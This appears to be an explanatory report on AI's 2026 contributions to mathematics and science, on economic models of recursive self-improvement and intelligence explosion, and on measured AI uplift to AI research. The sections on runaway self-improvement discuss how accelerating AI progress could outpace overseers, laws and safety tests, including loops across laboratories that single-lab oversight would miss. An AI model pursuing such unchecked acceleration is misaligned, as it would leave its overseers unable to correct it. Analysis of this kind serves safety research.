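The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. Zeros are the inputs at which the function equals zero, and they govern how the prime numbers are spread out. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Jarred Sumner, a staff member who was not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at proving the hypothesis and had left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude failed, but it proved that at least 67.2 per cent of the important zeros are on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6 per cent.

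OpenAI used far more computing power on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smoothly behaving fluid could develop a point where its speed becomes infinite. On 8 September OpenAI announced that this can happen. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and exchanged almost 5 million messages, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars.

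The strategy came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had shown how to stack infinitely many well-behaved flows so that the total blows up. Their method needed an outside force that was too rough to satisfy the terms of the prize, and the agents made that force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

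Credit is also in dispute. OpenAI started work after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a prize problem. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from the pair's work on its models.

In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Williams counts 706 significant results and reports that mathematicians now call the event "The Drop" (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and the manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372, roughly one in eleven. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

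One manuscript proved the Unique Games Conjecture. Computers cannot quickly find the best answer to many practical problems, such as how to divide a network in two while cutting as many links as possible, so programmers use methods that come close. The conjecture implies that, for many of these problems, getting even slightly closer than the standard methods do is as hard as finding the best answer. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought the proof introduced a completely new construction. This is stronger praise than the unit distance proof received. Still, a new construction can answer an old question without changing how people think about the subject.

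In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open question since the late 1970s. It concerns two ways to combine the entries in a square grid of numbers. The determinant adds some products of entries and subtracts others, and a computer can calculate it quickly. The permanent adds all the same products. The proofs show that no formula-like procedure can compute the permanent in a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the grid.

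On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, after several independent checking programs had accepted it, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Alpöge chose the problem and the general direction. He steered the work towards a setting where two ideas from a simpler problem might fit together, and Claude then went far beyond him. The argument also builds on one that an earlier mathematician, Sergei Stepanov, used on an easier problem related to the hypothesis. The work therefore drew on existing ideas and human guidance, but it also included a great deal that Alpöge did not foresee.

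It's too early to say whether the proof contains anything transformational. Tao said in March that proving the hypothesis would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Williams thinks the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell what other fields could learn from it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide for human readers, but it rests on thirteen statements that Rubinstein has yet to prove in ordinary mathematical language. Mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it holds up, a person will have reached the same goal independently.

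Some AI solutions matter less. The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of unsolved problems, and AI systems had solved three of them by the end of July. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026) reports that Epoch rated two of these results "Moderately interesting" and one "Solid".

### Drugs and viruses

In the natural sciences people still do most of the physical work. Software from the company Insilico Medicine picked out a protein as a target for treating a fatal scarring of the lungs, then helped to design a drug, rentosertib, that blocks it. Chemists still had to make the drug, and doctors had to give it to patients. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out on average about 98 millilitres more air than at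 the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. The results are encouraging but not conclusive, because the trial was small and mainly tested safety.

In *Robin*, Ghareeb and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents a larger share of the thinking. The agents read the literature on a common cause of blindness, proposed a way to treat it and chose drugs to test. People ran the experiments on cells, the agents analysed the data, and a second round led to ripasudil, which doctors already prescribe for glaucoma. This is useful combinational creativity, but people had chosen the wider goal, and results in cells may not hold in patients.

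King and colleagues (2025) went furthest from existing designs in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*. Their models, trained on DNA instead of ordinary text, wrote complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The team built and tested about 300 of them, and 16 worked. That success rate, about one in twenty, is not far below OpenAI's in October, but each failure took up laboratory time.

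### Has the rate of discovery risen?

A list of successes can't show whether discovery as a whole is getting faster, because people might have made many of the same discoveries anyway. METR therefore collected public records of many kinds of discoveries and looked for a change in slope around January 2026. It used AI agents to gather and analyse the data, and warned that some mistakes probably remained.

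The clearest change was in computer security. The developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the traffic on the internet, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026. METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of them. For cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosures rose from 9 in 2025 to 36 by late June 2026. Many of the flaws are minor, and those in cURL marked as found by AI were more often minor than the rest. The number of vulnerabilities recorded as exploited by attackers rose much more slowly, though these records can lag by months or years.

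METR found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but the acceleration was hard to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to a large preprint server roughly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. METR also checked well-known lists of open problems and found three problems that people had solved with AI in 2026, which it called weak evidence. The note came out before the Navier–Stokes proof, the October manuscripts and the Riemann proof, so its caution about mathematics is now out of date.

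Surprisingly, METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven measures of algorithmic progress, such as the strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and none of the gains METR recorded came from AI. In one public contest, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, but the five contributions credited to AI account for only a small share of that. OpenAI has since found a slightly faster Fourier transform, a basic tool of computing. This result is striking but doesn't by itself establish a trend.

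METR offered several possible explanations. People may have spent far more on using AI to find security flaws, or AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret. Some problems may also suit language models better than others. Secrecy could explain slow public progress in training methods, but it is a poor explanation for slow progress in chess programs.

### Why checking matters

Most of the successes so far are in fields where a computer can quickly tell whether an answer is right. One reason is that many failed attempts are tolerable when each can be checked quickly. At OpenAI's October rate, one success takes about eleven attempts. Running a proof checker eleven times is practical, but running eleven clinical trials for each useful drug would be ruinously expensive. Wood pointed out that we can't tell from the unit distance result how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.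 A reliable checker makes those mistakes much less harmful, and people can also use it to oversee a machine whose reasoning they can't follow.

Models are also easier to train when their work is easy to check, and METR's June 2026 progress report fits this pattern. Agents inside AI companies completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but they were significantly weaker on other work.

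Part of the pattern may come from how people measure achievements. A proof settles an open problem and a program's speedup can be measured, while biologists judge much of each other's work by its quality. AI could be making contributions to fields like biology that don't appear on any list.

AI seems to do best where answers are easy to check and people have overlooked something. Easy checking isn't enough on its own. A computer can score a chess program or a training method without human judgement, yet METR saw no clear acceleration there. People had already spent years improving these programs, which may have left fewer easy gains. The unit distance conjecture was different because most human effort had gone in the wrong direction.

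### Does solving a problem count as inventing?

People chose nearly all of the problems in this record. Erdős posed the unit distance problem, a mathematical institute put a prize on Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI assembled the 4,000 problems behind its October release. A reader might conclude that people did the real inventing by asking the questions, and that the machines only answered them.

It is too strict to count something as an AI system's invention only if the system also chose the problem. In 1714 the British Parliament offered a prize for a practical way to find longitude at sea, and the clockmaker John Harrison spent decades building a clock accurate enough to do it. He is credited with inventing the marine chronometer even though Parliament set the problem. By the same standard, the systems that disproved the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures produced something new that capable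 people had failed to find.

But much research doesn't start with a well-defined problem, and someone has to come up with the problems first. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians who examined the unit distance proof, said that many of his colleagues work on programmes rather than problems, and that AI had so far had minimal impact there. He also contrasted a person who picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply with AI systems that go through whole lists of problems and solve some of them.

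Tests on less tidy work support this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system that is supposed to judge its own discoveries.

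The results agree with the study Salvaggio described, in which agents did badly at choosing hypotheses. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) adds that these agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, so they weren't short of resources. Both tests are small, and Epoch's covers only one organisation's work. But they are better evidence about research as a whole than a list of solved problems, because nobody had reduced the tasks to questions with checkable answers.

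Gowers expects AI to be very good before long at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. Claude's work on the zeta function in August is a small step in that direction, because it failed to prove what Sumner had asked for but proved something else worthwhile. But AI may be able to help improve AI without being very good at choosing problems, because developers already have plenty of targets to give it, such as training a model to the same standard with less computing power.

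## Could AI speed up its own development without limit?

When AI systems help to develop better AI, each improvement can speed up the search for the next one. That alone doesn't guarantee runaway progress, because the next improvement may also be harder to find. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

### Returns on reinvested thought

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much an AI would gain by using its thinking to build better AI. He began with a simpler process, the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The reaction dies away if each neutron leads on average to less than one new neutron, and grows exponentially if it leads to more than one. In Fermi's reactor the average was 1.0006, and the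 neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes.

The reaction grew this slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come out late. If the prompt neutrons, which come out immediately, had given a multiplication factor of 1.0006 on their own, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a self-amplifying process therefore depends on how soon each round produces the next, as well as on how much each round adds.

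Yudkowsky described three outcomes for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", each gain in performance requires many times more computing power than the last, so using AI to improve itself soon yields almost nothing. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would then achieve little more than one copy would. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, and people have some time to react. In an "intelligence explosion", an AI improves its own software so quickly that it gets far ahead before anyone has built a new chip factory.

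Yudkowsky's main evidence for the explosion was human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so better brains did not become drastically harder to produce. Humans have also never been able to use their discoveries to make their own brains larger or faster, as an AI could. This is thin evidence, and Yudkowsky called his own summary of it "incredibly oversimplified". Natural selection doesn't work like a research laboratory, so the time it took is a poor guide to how much effort an engineer would need.

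In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom expressed a similar idea as a ratio, in which the rate of growth in intelligence equals the skilled effort put into improving it ("optimisation power") divided by its resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). The ratio helps organise the argument, but it can't settle anything until someone measures both quantities.

### The growth model

Economists had already built a model that could help. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth, and several groups have since applied it to AI. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units, it is:

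dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, training a model to a given level of capability takes half as much computing power. dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, and L is the amount of research labour.

The exponent λ (lambda) is the return to effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives A's percentage growth rate, L^λ / A^β. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, this growth rate halves every time A doubles.

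With a fixed human workforce, then, growth keeps slowing down. But suppose AI can do all the research. If the algorithms become twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. That makes the growth rate proportional to A^λ / A^β, or A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ is greater than β.

For example, suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of A takes six months. If λ is 1.2, each doubling raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 0.87 times as long. The first three doublings take 6, 5.2 and 4.5 months. Ten doublings, which make the algorithms about a thousand times as efficient, take just under three years. Because each doubling time is the same fraction of the one before, even infinitely many doublings would take only about 46 months in total, much as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds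 up to 1.

If λ is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last. The first three take 6, 6.9 and 7.9 months, and the first ten take about ten years in total. Progress never stops, but it keeps slowing even though machines do all the research.

Progress can accelerate without λ being above 1. A λ above 1 would mean that researchers become more productive when there are more of them, and most economists assume the opposite. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, λ is 1.2 times β and progress still accelerates, though more gently. Each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the last, and the infinite series of doubling times adds up to about 90 months.

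The values of 1.2 and 0.8 are close to some estimates economists have made of λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this ratio central to the debate in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which assumes that AI has fully automated AI research. They compared how quickly software had improved in several fields with how quickly research effort had grown, and estimated a range of 1 to 4. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists other central estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models.

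Most of these estimates are above 1, which favours acceleration, but they are very uncertain. The range around the 1.2 figure, for instance, runs from 0.4 to 3.6. The estimates also come from years when people did the research and, in AI, had rapidly growing amounts of computing power. Some of the progress that economists credit to research effort may have depended on that extra computing power.

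### Why the infinity belongs to the model

When λ is 1.2, A becomes infinite after 46 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working in the field believes this would actually happen. In the example, the fortieth doubling would take less than a day and leave the algorithms about a trillion times as efficient as at the start. Nobody has given a reason to think that such algorithms exist.

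Another problem is that the equation assumes every tiny improvement immediately contributes to the next one. In reality, people or AI systems have to design a change, test it, train a model and put that model to use. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and proves that capability can reach infinity by a given date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If every cycle takes at least a week, at most 52 fit into a year. Each makes a finite improvement, so the total is finite too.

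The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an explosion of this kind in 1985. Suppose that AI researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers and think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. If each doubling continues to take half as long as the last, they will have made infinitely many after four years. But a chip factory takes years to build, and faster thinking can shorten that only so far.

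None of this rules out very fast growth. If a system improved by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and the pattern continued, it would outpace any exponential without ever reaching infinity. Ord thinks growth could plausibly speed up while machines shorten the cycle, settle into a fast exponential once the cycle can't get much shorter, and finally level off. Where it levels off depends partly on whether ability itself has a ceiling.

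AI almost certainly can't speed up its own development without limit, but even a limited speed-up could leave its overseers in trouble. A thousandfold gain in three years would outpace most laws and safety tests if the systems' abilities grew by a comparable amount.

That "if" matters, because a rise in A doesn't by itself make any machine more intelligent. Ord points out that the model describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. A developer gets more and more copies of a system that can already do research, and would have to use them to build a more intelligent system.

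### Following the loop link by link

The simple model also combines many effects in λ and β. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, break the feedback into separate links that companies might be able to measure. They avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people define it so differently. They ask instead whether acceleration could be self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stayed fixed.

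They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. Suppose a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the capability of AI models by 2 per cent, and each 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up the discovery of better algorithms by 0.3 per cent. The strength of the loop is the product of the two elasticities, 2 × 0.3, or 0.6.

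Existing algorithms can also directly help or hinder further discoveries. If this effect has an elasticity of 0.2, the total is 0.8. Progress accelerates only if the total is above 1, so here it slows down. If capable models became more useful in research and the 0.3 rose to 0.5, the total would be 1.2 and progress would accelerate. In the simple growth model, the loop contributes λ and the direct effect contributes 1 − β, so their sum exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β.

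Good was therefore too quick to call the explosion unquestionable, because even fully automated research can slow down if the total is below 1. The total could also pass 1 while people are still doing part of the work.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold with an argument closer to Fermi's reactor. He compares how much an improvement boosts later research with how much harder further progress becomes. If the ratio is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. If the ratio is 1.2 and each cycle takes six months, the effect of an extra improvement takes almost four cycles, or about 23 months, to double, regardless of how much research the developer does in each cycle.

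Fast progress is therefore poor evidence of a runaway. A company that spends ten times as much on research may improve its models very quickly while the ratio stays below 1, and a loop that has just passed 1 may be too weak for anyone to notice. Burtsev also shows that a group of laboratories can pass the threshold together when none does so alone. If each of two laboratories gets 0.7 from its own improvements and 0.4 from the other's, the combined figure is 1.1. An overseer who checked only one laboratory's internal loop would miss this.

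### Narrow gains and growth spurts

A system could keep getting better at AI research without improving as much at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that help find better algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for AI to keep improving itself. AI might advance quickly in fields where results are easy to check while the rest of the economy changes much more slowly.

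Runaway gains in training efficiency therefore need not produce a machine that is good at persuasion or strategy. They might still do so indirectly, for example if they included a way for models to learn new skills from very little data. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a spillover possible, but their model does not specify its size.

Even the narrow loop may run for only a while. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power. If AI cuts one of them to a hundredth of that, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5, almost a twofold gain. Another hundredfold reduction in the same process would save less than half a unit. Further progress then depends on the other process, and if AI can't improve that one, the rapid gains will end.

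A spurt of AI progress can also end because it reaches a technical limit. If the low-level code that runs a model already achieves 50 per cent of a chip's theoretical maximum speed, further improvements can at most double that speed. AI will probably help most with this sort of code, since a computer can quickly measure how fast it runs. Better overall designs for models are harder to check, but they may offer much more room for improvement. A rapid series of small optimisations could therefore end well before progress became explosive.

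Tadepalli adds another reason why more labour may not be enough. In the simple growth model, enough first-year computer science students can replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. It is hard to believe that they could, or that a million copies of a mediocre AI researcher could. Tadepalli's own model therefore requires two kinds of progress. AI has to become able to do more research tasks, and it has to get more done per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already do.

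If only efficiency improves, the tasks people still have to do limit the pace. If AI only becomes able to do more tasks, the same computers have to spread their work over all of them. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from published evidence, and both kinds of progress were fast enough for an explosion in 49 per cent of them. He warns that this isn't the probability of one, since it depends on the ranges he chose. The more useful result is that efficiency was the slower of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. His central estimate of the return to efficiency research was 1.07, and progress slows if the return is below 1.

 

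The estimate of how fast AI takes over new tasks deserves less trust. It rests on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work that only people can still do. But the calculation uses measured completion times for 96 software and research tasks, and it measures difficulty only by length. A model that can program for days may still be unable to choose a promising hypothesis, even if an expert could do so in five minutes.

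### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how close AI is to the threshold using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. One unit is about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two successive Anthropic models.

In outline, they argue that gaining one unit of capability takes algorithms that are about 15 per cent more efficient. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so 15 per cent more efficiency takes about 15 per cent more research effort. A one-unit gain must therefore make research at least 15 per cent more productive to make up for the extra effort the next unit requires.

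Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025 that scored 16 units lower, to see how much each unit contributes. Anthropic's staff had reported getting about four times as much done with AI. Spread over 16 units, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent a unit, well below 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the real gain per unit may be even lower.

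The conclusion that AI has not reached the threshold is fragile, though. One cited estimate has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and all else is equal, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent figure. The estimated threshold could just as easily be too low. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort has achieved less and the threshold is higher.

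The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to rise, because a small improvement to a research assistant is worth more when the assistant is already capable. In a note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate suggests that the threshold isn't absurdly far away, and that nobody outside the companies has the data to locate it.

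### When AI pays for its own computers

All these calculations hold computing power fixed. But a company with better AI can sell more of it and use the money to buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds this economic feedback to technological feedback, in which progress in one field of research helps the others. Growth becomes explosive if the two together overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas, even if neither could do so alone.

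In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI fully automates software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches infinity within six years. Full automation of software research is a very large assumption, although the 5 per cent is very modest. They find that the result holds despite bottlenecks as long as AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50 per cent for better software, about 65 per cent for better chip technology and about 80 per cent for greater chip production. These odds are judgements, but their order makes sense because twice as many factories can make roughly twice as many chips without any new ideas.

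The loops that seem most likely to keep going are also the slowest. A developer can install better software in an afternoon, whereas a chip factory needs land, machinery, electricity and years of construction. Local opposition can also stop construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. An acceleration that depended on construction would be much easier for overseers to foresee and stop than one inside existing data centres.

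### Are ideas getting too hard to find?

The best-known evidence against runaway progress comes from ordinary research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared progress in several industries with the number of researchers behind it. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip, for example, had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI research follows the same pattern, AI systems may have to do more and more research just to maintain the current pace.

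The growth model already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, through β. Whether progress accelerates depends on whether the supply of research grows fast enough to make up for this difficulty. Chip density is the most famous example of the problem. In the four decades or so that Bloom and colleagues studied, it doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density. If chips had done all the research themselves, and research effort had grown in step with density, progress would have accelerated dramatically.

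The American economy as a whole would fail this test, since Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that doubling research effort brings only about a third of a doubling in productivity. Ideas get harder to find in almost every field, so that fact alone settles very little. To pass, AI research would need to resemble chip-making more than the average industry, and the estimates near 1 put it somewhere between the two.

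The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that accelerating growth over many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom provided the evidence it needs. He points to the growing difficulty of finding ideas, bottlenecks, and physical limits on hardware. He also argues that intelligence tends to grow much more slowly than the resources put into it. For example, steady gains in chess programs' ratings have required repeatedly multiplying their computing power.

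Ord offers a reply to the chess example, though he doesn't direct it at Thorstad. Chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. Stockfish has gained about 50 points a year, which is linear growth on this scale, but its odds of winning have grown by about a third every year, which is exponential. Nobody has shown which scale is right for intelligence, so we can't tell from the shape of the curve whether the returns are poor.

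This reply rebuts an argument that self-improvement would fizzle out, but it doesn't show that progress would explode. The feedback loop depends on how much more AI research a better system gets done, which a chess rating doesn't measure on any scale. Thorstad has good grounds for his position on the burden of proof. Recent estimates of λ divided by β at least concern the right quantity, but they are too close to 1 to meet his demand.

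His case is weaker against a shorter acceleration. Growth that sped up for ten doublings and then stopped could still change the balance of power between a developer and everyone else, even if it fell short of the many orders of magnitude that the hypothesis he attacks may require. The physical limits he mentions may also be a long way off for software, because better algorithms don't need smaller transistors.

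### Can thinking replace experiments?

Researchers test their ideas about AI by training models, which takes a great deal of computing power. Economists call this power "experiment compute", as distinct from the power used to train or run the final model. If a laboratory gained a million AI systems that could do research but no more computers, most of those systems might spend their time waiting for results.

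How serious this is depends on whether labour and computing power are substitutes or complements. Tea and coffee are substitutes, because someone who runs out of one can drink the other. Left and right shoes are complements, because extra left shoes are useless without right shoes to match.

Most pairs of inputs fall in between, and economists measure how easily one can replace the other with the elasticity of substitution. Inputs count as substitutes here if the elasticity is above 1 and as complements if it is below 1. Suppose a laboratory that depends equally on labour and experiment compute gets 100 times as much labour. If the elasticity is 2, its effective research effort rises about 30-fold. If the elasticity is 0.5, the effort doesn't quite double, and even infinite labour would only double it.

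In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) applied this to the growth model. If labour and computing power are substitutes, a runaway still requires λ to exceed β. If they are complements and computing power is fixed, a runaway requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research advances. But then a fixed number of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, so a complementary relationship between labour and computing power would probably rule out a runaway driven by software alone.

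They then tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If the companies responded by buying much more computing power per employee, that suggests they could use it in place of labour. This approach gave an elasticity of 2.58, so labour and computing power looked like good substitutes.

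The result changed completely when Whitfill and Wu counted experiments instead of raw computing power. They did this because a technique that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. These models have grown enormously. If a laboratory gets ten times as much computing power but its leading model needs twenty times as much, it can run only half as many full-size experiments. Computing power got cheaper, but each of these experiments got more expensive relative to wages. Companies still devoted a larger share of their spending to computing, which suggests that hiring more staff could not make up for running fewer experiments.

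This second approach gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that experiments and labour are perfect complements, so more of one would be no use without more of the other.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Both use only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and some of the wage data come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, but Epoch AI has estimated that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Assuming a fixed ratio especially weakens the second estimate, because it keeps the number of full-size experiments constant.

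The severity of the computing bottleneck depends on how far researchers can trust small experiments. If a test using a thousandth of the computing power predicts the full-size result, a laboratory can run a thousand tests with the computing power needed for one full-size test. A one-off gain like this would not change the long-run condition for an explosion. But if AI systems doing research kept getting better at learning from small experiments, the shortage of computing power would matter less over time. They might also choose their experiments more carefully, although current agents are bad at this.

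A related problem would remain even if a laboratory could run unlimited experiments. Research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, suggests that many past improvements in algorithms helped mainly in very large training runs. They estimate that efficiency in the main phase of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. If future ideas also need ever larger runs, a laboratory with a fixed stock of computers will eventually have algorithms that need more computers than it has. But researchers may have found algorithms that work best in large runs because they expected to have more computing power every year. If their computing power stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work without larger runs.

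A company could learn much more about these bottlenecks by giving its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this, but acknowledge that it would be expensive. Running the experiment with AI agents instead of people would cost less. It would be cheaper still to ask the company's research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.

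## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

To tell how close AI is to a runaway, we need to know how much it already helps the people who build it. The usual measure is uplift, the number of times more work a researcher gets done with AI than without it. Researchers can estimate their own uplift, but an experiment in 2025 showed that such estimates can be badly wrong.

### Slower, but sure of being faster

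In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 tasks to do on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for, so they couldn't reserve it for the tasks that suited it best. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The programmers had expected AI to save them about a quarter of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved about a fifth.

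The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's agents, so the slowdown itself is out of date. The misjudgement matters more, because experts were estimating their own speed on work they had just finished and were still wrong by roughly 40 percentage points.

METR (2026) published follow-up data the next February. Programmers who returned from the original trial now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier, but called its data very weak evidence of how much. Some programmers left jobs out of the study because they no longer wanted to do them without AI, which probably removed the jobs where it helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably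 time people who ran several agents at once.

So the experiment became harder to run as AI became more useful, because it needs people who are willing to work without AI.

In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents' median estimates were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and 3 times as fast. METR expected the change in speed to overstate the change in value, presumably because people use a fast tool for jobs that weren't worth doing before. Asked the same question about value at different dates, respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The March 2025 estimate covers roughly the period when METR's trial found that AI slowed programmers down. That gives some reason to doubt the survey's estimates, although the trial had different participants and measured speed,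 not value.

### Eight times as much code

Companies can count what their staff produce instead of asking them how much AI helps. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and that Claude wrote most of it. Anthropic warned that this figure almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity.

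There are good reasons for the warning. AI may write longer code than a person would for the same job. People also use AI to write code for less valuable tasks because it takes so little effort. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save four years of research, because Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend that long on them. Researchers also have to decide what to try, wait for experiments to finish and work out what the results mean.

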